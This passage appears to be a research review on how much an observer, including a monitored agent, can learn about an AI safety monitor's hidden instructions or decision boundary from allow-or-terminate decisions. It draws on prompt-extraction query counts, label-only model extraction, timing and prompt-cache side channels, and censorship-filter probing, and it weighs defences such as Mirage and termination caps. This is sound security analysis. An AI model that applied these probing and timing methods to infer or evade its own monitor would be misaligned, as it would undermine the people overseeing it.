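| Carlini and colleagues (2024) | 832 hidden neurons, trained | Up to millions of bends | All weights and signs | Slopes, sorting of bends, earlier layers |
| Ito and colleagues (2025) | Trained, 64 to 256 neurons per layer | Queries not counted | Combined weights of always-on neurons in one layer | Bends measured without error |
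| Chen and colleagues (2026) | 256 hidden neurons, trained | 4.9 billion queries for the third layer | Two layers and part of a third, without signs | None in the steps tested |
| Ito and colleagues (2026) | 64 or 96 hidden neurons, trained | 5.3 billion or 106 billion queries | All but the nearly inactive neurons | None |

In all four experiments, the researchers assumed that the attacker knows the network's layout and can submit any numbers as inputs, and that the network calculates very precisely.

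The 2026 attack by Ito and colleagues used far more queries than the counting limit requires. Their smaller network has 13,546 parameters, and describing each to about 17 binary digits, roughly the accuracy they achieved, takes about 230,000 bits. A choice among ten labels carries at most 3.3 bits, so the counting limit is about 70,000 queries. The attack used more than 70,000 times that number, almost all of them to collect bends in the boundary. Each bend took about 266,000 queries because the attacker has to measure the boundary's slope on both sides of the bend in all 784 input directions.

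This gap protects larger networks in practice. If the number of queries needed to find each bend grows in proportion to the number of inputs, collecting a million bends from the network that Carlini and colleagues used would take about a trillion queries. But this protection exists only because the known methods are inefficient, and methods can improve quickly, as the work on sorting bends shows.

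### Recovering a hidden prompt from text

A monitor's weights may not be secret. Many operators build on a published or rented language model and want to hide the prompt rather than the weights. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured how many queries an attacker needs to recover a language model's hidden system prompt, the instructions its developer gives it before a conversation begins. They also studied attacks that get a model to produce harmful output or to reproduce text that its developers had tried to make it forget.

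They tested seven models: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. In the set-up, they describe using GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 only for the harmful-output task, but they report results on all three tasks for all seven models. For prompt recovery, they drew 1,000 test prompts from a public collection and counted an attempt as successful if the recovered text scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. They stopped each attempt after 2,000 queries.

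The attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with the model's numerical scores for each token, the answer with the model's written reasoning, or all of these. Across the three tasks, the attacker needed about a thousand queries with only answers, about a hundred with scores as well, and a few dozen with the full reasoning.

Kaneko and Baldwin then compared the number of queries with an estimate of the information in each reply. If doubling the information halves the number of queries, a plot of the two on logarithmic scales has a slope of −1. For attackers who adapted each query to earlier replies, the average slopes for the seven models were between −0.97 and −1.03. Kaneko and Baldwin reported that none differed significantly from −1. One of the tests on DeepSeek-R1 did have a p-value of 0.039, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but one such result is unsurprising in 21 tests.

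For attackers who did not adapt, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, so extra information in the replies saved them little or nothing. Adaptive questioning also helped the observer who searched for a threshold by halving, but here attackers could use the extra information only if they adapted.

These numbers do not apply directly to an allow-or-terminate monitor, because even the least revealing setting showed the attacker the full text of every answer, and one answer can contain an entire prompt. A thousand queries therefore measures how long it took to get a sufficiently revealing answer, not how many small clues the attacker had to combine. Someone observing a monitor gets only small clues, at most one bit per decision. A thousand decisions carry at most 1,000 bits, about a third of the rough estimate for a 3,000-character prompt.

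The "bits" that Kaneko and Baldwin estimated also differ, because they measure how much each reply revealed about whether the attack had succeeded, rather than about the prompt. They concluded that keeping leakage below one bit per query forces attackers to use many queries. This would be poor guidance for a monitor if the bits described the prompt, because 20 of a monitor's decisions can be enough to identify one of a million known templates, even though each decision carries at most one bit.

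When Kaneko and Baldwin made the models' wording less varied, each reply leaked less and attacks took more queries. Making a monitor's decisions less random has the opposite effect. A monitor has no wording to vary, so the change only removes noise, and each decision reveals more.

### Testing the formula

Kaneko and Baldwin's main theorem gives a minimum number of queries for any attacker:

*n* ≥ log₂(1/*e*) / *I*

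As in Fano's inequality, *n* is the number of queries, *e* the probability of error and *I* the most information, in bits, that one reply can reveal. The formula fails for the simplest possible secret, so it is not a reliable basis for limits on queries.

If a monitor never makes a mistake and is equally likely to forbid or allow all outgoing email, submitting one email is enough to learn which rule it follows. Yet the formula requires seven queries for an error of at most 1% (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64, rounded up) and 20 for an error of one in a million.

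The formula also fails when the monitor is noisy. If the monitor gives the wrong answer at random 10% of the time, each decision carries about 0.53 bits, and by the formula an observer needs 13 queries for a 1% error rate. But an observer who submits the email five times, restarting after each termination, and takes the majority answer is wrong only 0.86% of the time.

The proof correctly starts from the requirement that the replies supply the difference between the observer's initial and final uncertainty. It then puts the final uncertainty below log₂(1/*e*), but mistakenly uses this upper limit as the minimum information the replies must supply. For a fair yes-or-no secret, the correct requirement is *n* × *I* ≥ 1 − H(*e*). At a 1% error, this is 0.92 bits, which a single noiseless decision can supply.

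The valid form of the bound is the one Kaneko and Baldwin derive for a secret with *K* equally likely values, which has (1 − *e*) log₂ *K* − 1 in place of log₂(1/*e*). This is the Fano bound from learning theory. With only two possible secrets it is negative, so it holds but rules nothing out. They get the shorter formula, log₂(1/*e*), by assuming that *K* is large. For a 1% error, *K* has to be at least about 211.

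Above that size, the short formula is valid but can be far too weak. The table compares the two for noiseless yes-or-no decisions and a 1% error.

| Secret | Short formula | Fano bound | Enough in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two policies | 7 | No limit | 1 |
| One of a million templates | 7 | 19 | 20, if queries can halve the list |
| A prompt holding 3,000 bits | 7 | 2,969 | Unknown |

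An operator who relied on the short formula would overestimate how well a yes-or-no secret is protected and greatly underestimate how well a long, original prompt is protected. The slopes near −1 cannot show which formula is right, because both formulas divide by *I* and so predict the same slope. They differ in the numerator, which the slope does not measure.

### Checking whether a known prompt is in use

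Sometimes an observer already has a prompt and only wants to know whether a system is using it. A company might suspect a rival of copying its prompt, or someone might guess that a monitor runs on a published template. Because the answer is only yes or no, finding it takes far fewer queries than recovering an unknown text.

Kaneko and Baldwin's second theorem addresses secrets of this kind. It gives the same expression, log₂(1/*e*)/*I*, as an approximate upper limit on the average number of queries for an observer who keeps asking until the evidence is strong enough. The expression makes more sense in this role. In the noisy email example, an observer could stop as soon as one answer had come up three more times than the other. This takes fewer than four queries on average, well below the formula's limit of 12.5, and gives the wrong result about once in 730 attempts.

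To run such a test on a monitor, the observer needs an input that would produce different results under the known prompt and the likely alternatives. Anyone with the prompt and a similar language model can search for one without querying the real monitor. An operator who counts logged queries would therefore see only the final few used for the test itself.

Ending the run at the first termination makes a noisy test much less reliable, because no further answers can correct a false termination. Suppose the known prompt terminates an input 10% of the time, the alternative terminates it 90% of the time, and each prompt is equally likely to be in use. If the observer can restart after each termination, five queries bring the error below 1%. If the first termination ends the run, the error never falls below 10%, however many times the observer plans to repeat the input.

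This protection depends entirely on noise. If the known prompt always allows an input that the alternative always terminates, the observer can tell from one decision which prompt is in use. If it is the known prompt, the observer learns this without causing a termination.

### When an objection ends the session

The label-only experiments show that a system's inner workings can be recovered even when it outputs only a label. With enough queries, the shape of the boundary between labels was enough to rebuild nearly all of a small trained network. A narrow output is therefore not reliable protection for a monitor that restarts freely after every termination.

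But this kind of extraction requires crossing the boundary many times. To locate one point on it, the attacker repeatedly halves the distance between two inputs with different labels. If a two-label version of the smaller 2026 attack needed the same 5.3 billion queries and half of them caused terminations, one-minute restarts alone would take about 5,000 years. If terminations were capped at ten, 5.3 billion decisions could carry only about 300 bits, while describing the network takes about 230,000.

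An attacker could cause fewer terminations by approaching the boundary in small steps from the permitted side. This would take many more queries, and the cap would still apply.

Text is a further obstacle because shell commands can't be blended smoothly. With images, an attacker can submit any blend of two to locate the boundary to many decimal places. The experiments also used small networks with a known layout, while a language model is much larger and a different kind of network.

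The secret in the prompt experiments is closer to what an operator wants to protect, but the output is less like the monitor's because the attackers saw full sentences. A failed attempt also used up only one of their 2,000 queries. If the first refusal had ended the attack and counted towards a shared cap, the adaptive attackers would have lost the feedback that made them so much more efficient.

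Neither Kaneko and Baldwin nor the teams working on label-only extraction measured how much of a prompt an observer can recover from allow-or-terminate decisions. A direct test would need monitors with known prompts, observers who see only the decisions, and sessions that end at the first termination. It would have to report recovery against total terminations across all sessions, because query counts alone would not show the effect of the cap.

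## Experiments on what response times reveal

The teams that rebuilt classifiers from bare labels did not use how long each label took to arrive, but timing can make such attacks stronger. *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* (2023) describes attacks on an object detector that worked much better when they used the running time of one processing step as well as the labels. An observer of an allow-or-terminate monitor can also measure the delay before each decision, which in common designs depends on the input.

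### Why a monitor's delay varies

Monitors that check actions in stages usually do so to save time and money, since most of an agent's actions are harmless and don't need a long examination. Claude Code's classifier has two stages, and Anthropic limits the first to a single token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes similar cascades, in which a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, screens inputs for a more expensive language model. One such cascade achieved most of the language model's performance and cost little more than the probe alone. If a cascade takes a long time to allow an action, that suggests the first check found the action suspicious.

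Reasoning also takes a variable amount of time. A language model writes one token at a time, so a monitor that reasons longer about borderline actions takes longer to decide on them. Response time is only a rough sign of how borderline an action is, because some inputs cause long reasoning for no obvious reason. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) cites a report of one innocuous-looking prompt that triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. The survey also covers early-exit networks, which vary how much computation they do as they run. A monitor of this kind could decide clear cases after a few layers and use the whole network only for hard ones.

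Response time can be a good substitute for the length of a model's output. *Time Will Tell* (2024) tested this on Gemma 2, an open model, using classification tasks run on a local machine. An attacker who knew only the response time inferred the model's answers almost as well as one who knew the exact number of output tokens, with an average difference of 3.5%.

Caching also makes response times vary. A server can store the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuse them for later prompts that begin the same way. A monitor's instructions often come first and stay the same from check to check, so the server usually has those results stored. If the operator edits the instructions, the next check may be slower, and an observer might notice that they changed without learning how.

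### How many bits a delay can carry

How much an observer learns from a delay depends on how precisely they can measure it. Brumley and Boneh showed in 2003 that an attacker on a local network could recover a web server's private encryption key by timing its responses. In 2009, Crosby, Wallach and Riedi reported that an attacker who filtered out network noise could time events to within 15 to 100 microseconds across the internet, and to within about 100 nanoseconds on a local network.

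*GATEBLEED* (2025) describes a delay of up to 20,000 processor cycles, or about 10 microseconds, when an AI accelerator built into a chip changes its power state. Under realistic noise, 500 trials were enough to detect the delay with 99% confidence.

Observers of language models rarely need such precision. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) points out that these models often take a fraction of a second to generate one token. A hundred tokens of reasoning could therefore delay a decision by a second or more, which an observer could notice with an ordinary clock.

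If a monitor can terminate an agent at any moment in a 10-second window, and an observer can time the termination to within 10 milliseconds, the observer can distinguish 1,000 moments. The timing can therefore carry up to log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, while the decision to allow or terminate carries at most one. Each tenfold improvement in precision adds only 3.3 bits, so an observer who can measure only to within 100 milliseconds could still receive 6.6 bits.

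A compromised monitor could use all ten bits by choosing when to terminate, but an honest monitor reveals less because its delays are not spread evenly over the window. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code's classifier, the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage blocked 0.4% of all harmless actions. At those rates, the decisions alone carry at most 0.038 bits per harmless action. An observer who can also tell whether the second stage ran gets up to 0.44 bits, nearly twelve times as much.

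Repeated measurements can average out noise, but only if the observer can repeat the event. An agent can submit a permitted action many times and average the delays. But if the first termination ends the run for good, the observer gets only one measurement of the delay before termination.

### Shared prompt caches

If a provider's customers share one cache, a fast response can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024. In the main test, one account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared response times for 250 of the second account's prompts with those for 250 entirely new prompts.

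Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers. A single response time was fairly good evidence of a match. Average precision was mostly around 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. This measure is the share of suspected matches that were real, averaged over different thresholds for suspecting a match. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them of the results.

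The signal was strong for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more but no better than chance for very short ones. A monitor's 3,000-character instructions would take up 750 to 1,000 tokens, near the bottom of the range where the method worked well. Caching was also not always detectable from response times. DeepSeek's service reported how many tokens it had taken from its cache, but Gu and colleagues found no significant difference in its response times.

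They also tried to recover another user's prompt one token at a time, but could not do it in practice. They could not reliably detect whether one more token was in the cache, and a single wrong token ruins every later guess. Repeating a measurement does not help much, because the attacker's own query may have put the prompt in the cache.

A shared cache would therefore be more useful to an observer for confirming a guess about a monitor's instructions than for recovering unknown ones. An observer with a copy of a published template might learn that someone on the same service had recently used it. The observer would need access to that service, and giving each user a separate cache would remove the leak.

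### Faster generation and packet sizes

Speculative decoding makes a language model faster by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. Predictable text arrives quickly because the large model accepts most of the drafted tokens. The speed of a response therefore depends on its content, even when encryption hides the words.

Carlini and Nasr tested five methods of this kind on open systems. An observer of the encrypted traffic had to work out whether a simulated user was asking for medical advice or help with programming. After several rounds of conversation, the observer was right between 89.5% and 99.8% of the time, depending on the method. They also tested commercial models with a simpler task, in which the observer had to distinguish a request for 50 random numbers from a request for the first 50 numbers in order. For GPT-3.5, accuracy was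 94.7%.

Claude 3 Opus was harder to attack through timing because its server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. Timing alone gave 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Carlini and Nasr then used the size of each packet to estimate how many tokens it held, corrected the timings, and reached 100%. Much of the apparent success of timing attacks on language models similarly depends on packet sizes.

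Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, compared packet size and delay directly. When the large model accepts a draft, several tokens go out together in a larger packet. In local tests of three decoding methods, an observer who had recorded the patterns for 50 medical questions could identify which one a user had asked with 91.6% to 100% accuracy. The observer used packet size, which reveals the number of tokens sent at each step, so these figures do not measure what delays reveal.

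For a fourth method, they used a server more than 1,500 miles from the user. They identified the question 77.6% of the time from packet sizes but only 14.4% of the time from the intervals between packets, compared with 2% for guessing. When they simulated a heavy load on the server, accuracy from timing fell to 6.4%. They reported no change for packet sizes, but their method grouped packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of each other, so a real load might have affected those results too.

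Microsoft researchers found a similar difference across many more models. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to identify conversations about the legality of money laundering from encrypted traffic. They sent 100 versions of a question on this topic 100 times each to 28 models, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained three kinds of classifier on packet sizes, the times between packets, or both.

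They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a classifier finds more of the target conversations with fewer false alarms, and treated 50% as the score for guessing. With one kind of classifier, the median score was about 97% for packet sizes alone and 71% for timing alone. In the published table, a similar figure for packet sizes, 97.1%, is labeled an average, but the mean of its 28 entries is about 89%. Timing mattered more for some models that sent many tokens at once. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, another classifier scored 83.4% with timing and 78.5% with sizes.

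McDonald and Bar Or estimated how well an observer could find conversations about the topic on a large network where only one in 10,000 was about it. For 17 of the 28 models, the observer could find a fifth of these conversations with no false alarms. They extrapolated these results from a much more balanced test, and real traffic would be more varied.

They also tried three defences, which lowered the models' scores by only about three to five percentage points in their main comparison. Adding random text to hide packet sizes lowered one model's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending dummy packets lowered most models' timing scores by three to eight points but doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had introduced fixes by the time the paper appeared, so the main results describe those companies' systems before the fixes.

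A monitor's bare decision has almost no packet-size pattern to observe, so the weaker timing results are the relevant ones. Even these may overestimate what a single decision reveals, because McDonald and Bar Or used a series of gaps between packets and one decision gives only one delay. But an observer who watches a monitor for a whole run can collect a series of delays.

### Mirage and the need to probe repeatedly

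One defence takes advantage of how little information each measurement gives the attacker. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) studied servers that share cached prompts among customers. An attacker who knows the start of someone's prompt sends it with a guess at what comes next. A fast response suggests that the guess is right.

Each guess, or probe, reveals at most one bit if the attacker learns only whether it matched. The exact response time can reveal more, because it also depends on how much of the prompt matched. If a match could end at any of 1,000 positions, the response could carry up to about 10 bits. A private document or a system prompt usually contains far more information than that. Yan and Zhang use Fano's inequality to show that an attacker must therefore send many probes, all beginning with the same known text. Ordinary users seldom do this, so the server can detect the attack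 without identifying which text is secret.

In practice, attackers need many more probes than the inequality requires. In one attack, the secret token was one of 467 candidates, or about 9 bits, but each failed guess ruled out only one candidate, as with a password. On the largest model, 100 probes succeeded 21.6% of the time, almost exactly the share of candidates they covered.

The defence, Mirage, keeps a separate score for each authenticated user and sensitive opening. A new continuation raises the score by one, but repeating an earlier one does not, and the score falls by 0.5% a second. The first new continuation goes through at normal speed. A second one soon afterwards pushes the score over the limit, and the server begins to delay responses to that user's prompts with that opening. If no further probes arrive, the score returns to the limit after about 138 seconds.

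While Mirage is delaying responses, a fast response from the cache arrives as late as it would if the server had processed the whole prompt again. Mirage aims for a delay longer than about 97% of recent uncached response times, plus a safety margin. It delays every later token by the same amount, because holding back only the first would release the others in a burst. It also shuffles responses to probes sent together, since their order could reveal which one matched. The processor keeps working at full speed because Mirage delays only the delivery.

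Yan and Zhang tested Mirage against three published attacks on three models. They used 500 invented medical consultations, and the server handled one request at a time, which made the timing signal clearer for the attacker. The table shows each attack's success rate without Mirage and its highest success rate on any model with Mirage.

| What the attacker recovered | 1.8B model | 8B model | 14B model | Highest with Mirage |
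|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, from response times | 6.2% | 33.4% | 92.4% | 0.2% |
| A name and a medical condition, from response times | 0% | 34.2% | 59.4% | 0.4% |
| One token, from the order of responses | 67.6% | 81.8% | 68.8% | 0% |

The timing attacks worked best on the largest model (14 billion parameters), because it takes the longest to process a prompt that is not in the cache.

Mirage slowed ordinary users' requests very little. On the 8-billion-parameter model, a first request with a sensitive opening took a median of 150 milliseconds, compared with 149 without Mirage. The same request took 418 milliseconds when the opening was under attack. Delaying every sensitive request from the start would have made everyone wait about that long. Giving each customer a separate cache also stopped the attacks, but it slowed ordinary requests on the largest model by about 45%.

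Mirage performs worse when it cannot tell users apart. In a test where all users shared one score, their ordinary questions looked like an attack, and Mirage delayed 93% of them, raising the response time from 25 milliseconds to 87. Giving each user a separate score reduced the share of delayed questions to zero, but only in a simulation.

Some information still leaks with the delay in place. A classifier that looked at 20 repeated measurements could barely separate real cache misses from delayed matches, scoring 0.53 where 0.5 is guessing. Yan and Zhang convert this to at most 0.06 bits per probe. At that rate, extracting 3,000 bits would take about 50,000 probes. The estimate is shaky because their formula requires the classifier's accuracy, but they used the area under the ROC curve. A stronger test that included the gaps between tokens scored up to 0.63 on the largest model, which would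 be 0.26 bits per probe by the same conversion.

Their guarantee for the first, undelayed probe is also too strong for short secrets. They limit its success to the chance of guessing the secret without timing information. This counts only a probe that matches, but a failed probe also gives information. If a secret has two equally likely values, a single reliable probe reveals it whether or not the guess was right, while their limit would be 50%.

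A patient attacker could wait for the score to fall between probes. In a worst-case test on the smallest model, this attack succeeded 76.5% of the time. The test reset the score to zero before each guess, kept the victim's prompt in the cache throughout, and prevented the attacker's own probes from interfering. Yan and Zhang argue that these conditions would not occur together in practice, because other customers' traffic would push the prompt out of the cache during the long waits.

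Mirage was also adapted for caches that match questions by meaning. This version counts how many different subjects a user asks about in quick succession, so rewording one question does not trigger it. Without it, an attacker trying to identify which of 40 medical topics another user had asked about succeeded 54% to 62% of the time. With it, the attacker succeeded 1% to 3% of the time, about the same as guessing.

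### From serving systems to monitors

No published study appears to have measured what a safety monitor's delay reveals about its instructions or its decision boundary. The closest figures, cited in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), are delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models, which screen a language model's inputs or outputs. They do not show how much a single model's delay varies with its input. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the monitor may have a small effect on how quickly tool calls run.

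The claim that monitors leak information through their delays, as serving systems do, is therefore an inference. It is strongest for a two-stage monitor whose second stage adds a second or more of reasoning, because that delay is much larger than ordinary network noise. It is weaker for small timing differences between two actions that both pass the first check.

Several conditions could hide even a large difference. A server that processes requests in batches may hold one check until others are ready, and a busy server may make every check slow. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, simulated load reduced timing accuracy from 14.4% to 6.4%. Changes to the server can also make old measurements useless. Carlini and Nasr repeated their attack on GPT-3.5 over a month, and its success suddenly fell to the level of guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

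An agent's own work adds more noise to the timing. If the agent sees only when a command finishes, the delay includes the time the command took to run, which may vary far more than the time the check took. A terminated command never runs, so its delay doesn't include this noise, but the agent is terminated too and can't measure it. Someone reading a log with separate times for the request and the decision would avoid both problems.

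Mirage's approach would also need changes before it could protect a monitor. It does not cover leaks from the number of tokens a model generates, and a reasoning monitor's delay would come from the tokens it generates. Its defense against patient attackers depends on the secret leaving the cache, but a monitor's instructions may stay in use for months. Its detector relies on the attacker needing many probes. An observer trying to identify which of 1,000 known policies a monitor uses might need only ten well-chosen queries, which would be hard to distinguish from an agent's ordinary work.

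## Deployed filters whose hidden rules were inferred from blocking

Laboratory experiments leave out many of the problems that arise when a filter is in daily use. The filter misses things, its operator changes the rules, and it may ban people who test it too often. Researchers have met all of these while studying real systems that gave outsiders about one bit at a time. The systems include web servers that closed a connection when a message had the wrong format, China's national firewall, and the filters on Chinese chat, translation and AI services.

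### Servers that revealed whether a message was well formed

In the 1990s, browsers began to protect web traffic with a protocol called SSL, the ancestor of today's TLS. The browser chose a random secret, on which the session's security depended, and sent it to the server encrypted with the server's public key. The encryption method, RSA, works on large numbers, so a standard called PKCS #1 set out how to turn the secret into one. The number had to begin with the bytes 00 and 02, followed by at least eight random nonzero bytes, a zero byte and the secret itself. If the server decrypted a message and found a different layout, it sent an alert and closed the connection; otherwise it continued the session.

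In 1998, this single bit turned out to be enough to decrypt messages. Bleichenbacher, in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, considered an attacker who has recorded an encrypted number *m* and wants to read it. RSA lets anyone multiply the hidden number by a number *s* of their choice without knowing what the hidden number is. The attacker sends the altered message to the server, which usually finds the wrong layout and closes the connection. If the server carries on, the attacker knows that the product begins with 00 and 02, which means that

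2*B* ≤ *m s* mod *n* < 3*B*

Here *n* is part of the public key, "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*, and *B* is 2^(8(*k* − 2)) for a *k*-byte key. This condition holds only if *m* lies in one of certain intervals. A second accepted message gives another set of intervals, and *m* must lie where the two sets overlap. Once a single interval remains, the attacker chooses multipliers so that each further acceptance cuts it roughly in half, until only one value is left.

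Bleichenbacher expected the attack to take about a million messages for a 1,024-bit key. In tests with 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys, it took between 300,000 and 2 million. A 1,024-bit key hides a number of about 1,000 bits, so the attack uses roughly a thousand times as many messages as the counting limit requires.

Nearly all of those queries go into finding the first few acceptances. By Bleichenbacher's cautious estimate, only about one random message in 364,000 has the right format, so the attacker learns almost nothing from a closed connection. Finding three acceptances takes about 1.09 million messages, and the responses together can carry at most about 60 bits. Narrowing the interval to a single number then takes only about 11,000 more queries, because the attacker knows enough about *m* to choose multipliers that succeed about one time in eleven. With certain unusual key lengths, random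 messages pass much more often, and about 8,000 queries would be enough for the whole attack.

Bleichenbacher warned that error messages could reveal whether a message had the right format even when a server made further checks. Of the three SSL servers Hal Finney examined, one checked only the format. Another checked more but sent different alerts for different errors, which still gave an attacker the necessary bit. Only the third avoided the leak. A server that always sends the same alert can also reveal the bit through its response time if it verifies a signature only when the format is right.

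Researchers also improved the attack over time. In *The ROBOT Attack*, Böck, Somorovsky and Young credit Klima, Pokorny and Rosa with an improvement in 2003, and Romain Bardou and others with a much more efficient version in 2012 that needed fewer connections.

The designers of TLS kept the vulnerable kind of encryption and added countermeasures. When researchers showed that these were incomplete, the designers added more complicated ones, which many vendors implemented incorrectly. In 2017, Böck and colleagues found the flaw in products from at least seven vendors and on subdomains of 27 of the 100 most popular web domains. Facebook and PayPal were affected, and the researchers demonstrated the attack by signing a message with Facebook's private key.

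They changed the original attack only slightly. Besides distinctive alerts, they looked for timeouts, connection resets and duplicate alerts, any of which could reveal whether a message was well-formed. They advised operators to switch off this kind of encryption. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told them that only about 1% of its connections still used it.

A secure server was also at risk if it shared its key with a vulnerable one, because the attacker could send the queries to the vulnerable server. Copies of a monitor that share instructions would have the same weakness, since an observer could query whichever copy revealed the most.

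### The firewall that resets connections

China's national firewall acts as an allow-or-terminate monitor for web traffic. It reads unencrypted requests as they pass, and if it detects a banned term, it sends both computers a signal that resets the connection. The computers can try again, but the firewall keeps disrupting traffic between them for about 90 seconds.

In *ConceptDoppler*, Crandall, Zinn and colleagues (2007) tested words by sending them from outside China to a Chinese search site. They waited 5 seconds after an ordinary reply and 100 seconds after a reset, so 2,500 words took an average of 3.5 hours. At that rate, testing all 942,033 terms they had drawn from the Chinese-language Wikipedia would have taken about 55 days. Flooding the network with tests would have been faster, but they considered that an abuse of other people's equipment.

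Instead, they tested only words related to subjects the government might consider sensitive. To find these words, they used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that places words close together if they tend to appear in documents about the same things. They chose twelve starting concepts, including the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, Taiwan and tsunamis, and tested the 2,500 terms closest to each.

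This took about 42 hours and uncovered 122 banned terms. The best list started from the *Epoch Times*, a newspaper linked to the Falun Gong movement, and contained 37 banned terms, compared with four in a random list of the same length. By the entropy formula, a test from the random list carried at most 0.017 bits, while one from the best list carried up to 0.11. But the list that started from Falun Gong's founder, Li Hongzhi, contained no banned terms, so knowing the subject did not guarantee success.

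A reset also doesn't show which part of the text caused it. The firewall blocked the Chinese name of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, an unlikely target for censorship. Crandall and colleagues tested shorter strings and found that the name's last two characters, pronounced "falen", were enough to cause a reset. They suspected that the censors had listed these characters to catch alternative spellings of Falun Gong.

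The firewall produced both false negatives and false positives. During a three-day test, it sometimes let through more than a quarter of requests containing a known banned term. On the routes to 84 of 296 Chinese web addresses, it did not filter that term at all. Faulty equipment can also reset connections, and the researchers removed 56 false positives from their results by hand.

Such errors matter most when banned terms are rare. *Chinese Wall or Swiss Cheese?* (Rambert, Weinberg and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study by a researcher named Chu, who tested 50 million Wikipedia addresses and identified 936 rules by 2014, or about 53,000 tests for each rule. When Rambert and colleagues took their own measurements, the firewall missed up to 25% of requests it should have blocked and reset 1% to 3% of harmless ones. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a single pass through 50 million addresses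 would produce 500,000 false alarms, hundreds of times the number of rules.

Rambert and colleagues therefore repeated each request until they got the same result ten times in a row. If the errors were independent, the chance of a banned term getting through all of any given ten attempts would be about one in a million. The repetition slowed each test but removed most of the protection that the firewall's unreliability might have given its list.

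Researchers discovered by accident that the firewall enforced a short list of terms on every request and a longer list only on requests that also contained the English word "search". They then tried the 10,000 most common other English words, and none had the same effect. Observers who left out "search" would have concluded that most of the longer list did not exist, however often they repeated their tests.

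The list had also changed. Of 451 terms retested from Chu's list, the firewall still consistently blocked only 78. Those 78 concerned lasting subjects such as Tiananmen Square and anti-censorship software, while many of the new terms referred to recent events such as the COVID-19 pandemic. If the list changed at a steady rate, the censors replaced roughly a quarter of it each year.

### Which words blocked a chat message

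The Chinese social media platform WeChat filters chat messages by combinations of keywords, blocking a message only if it contains every keyword in a combination. Researchers look for these combinations by sending the text of news articles on sensitive subjects. When the filter blocks an article, they send altered copies to find which words triggered the block, much as Angluin's learner tests altered versions of a counterexample.

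Xiong and Knockel (2019) found in *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering* that the procedure earlier researchers had used gave wrong results in 44% of test cases, mainly because it missed parts of a rule that appeared more than once in an article. They replaced it with a method that borrows from group testing and needs on average 10.3% as many messages. A summary of the paper by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, gives the averages as 35 messages per article for the new method and 343 for the old one.

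An average of 35 messages is about what binary search would need. Suppose an article has 1,000 characters and the rule has two parts. The observer has to find where each part begins and ends, which makes four positions. Finding one position among 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no answers, so finding all four takes about 40 messages, or fewer if the observer uses the fact that keywords are short.

Sending test messages on WeChat was expensive because, according to Lantern, platforms had begun to require real phone numbers for new accounts and banned test accounts that sent too much sensitive content. The cost of registering accounts was the main limit on the scale of the research, which identified 1,956 keyword combinations between September 2017 and October 2018. At 35 messages each, isolating that many combinations takes about 69,000 messages, compared with about 670,000 using the older method.

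Later studies covered many more platforms. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) reported more than 60,000 censorship rules on eight search platforms available in China, including Baidu, Weibo and Microsoft Bing. *Lost in Translation* (Ruo, Knockel and Reichert, 2024) found 11,634 rules on five online translation services. These services usually deleted the offending sentence or returned nothing.

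They began with 18,863 people's names and 505,904 rules that researchers had found in other products, which gave them a large head start. They also joined many candidates into one text, so that a single uncensored translation ruled them all out. If the service censored the text, they used a group-testing method to isolate the cause.

Baidu's translator censored the name of Jo Jung-suk, a South Korean actor. Further tests showed that the filter was triggered by a single rare character in his name, which critics use to mock China's leader, Xi Jinping. The researchers could identify the character from the filter's decisions, but they needed to know Chinese political jokes to understand why the censors had listed it. They found no explanation for the censorship of several other entertainers' names.

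The method worked less well on Youdao, where Ruo and colleagues found most of their rules. Some of the apparent rules were too strange for a person to have written, including one that required the character for "screw" to appear six times along with several other characters. Ruo and colleagues suspected that Youdao was using a machine learning classifier as well as a word list. Their method describes every blocked text as a combination of keywords, so it can produce a list of keywords even for a filter that has none. An observer who assumed that a monitor built on a language model followed a list would have the same problem.

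### Filters on AI services

Filters on AI services have to classify text that a model words differently each time. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied where and how consistently five Chinese chat services (Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen) blocked content. They asked 80 potentially sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and repeated each question five times on every service. They did not try to reconstruct the rules behind the blocking.

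Filters that examined the user's question were very consistent, and four of the five services blocked the same questions every time. Filters that examined the model's answer were less consistent. Of the 349 questions that led to a blocked answer at least once, only 29 did so in all five attempts. Ablove and colleagues found more consistent blocking when a question reliably drew out sensitive content, such as Xi Jinping's name in answer to a question about who leads China.

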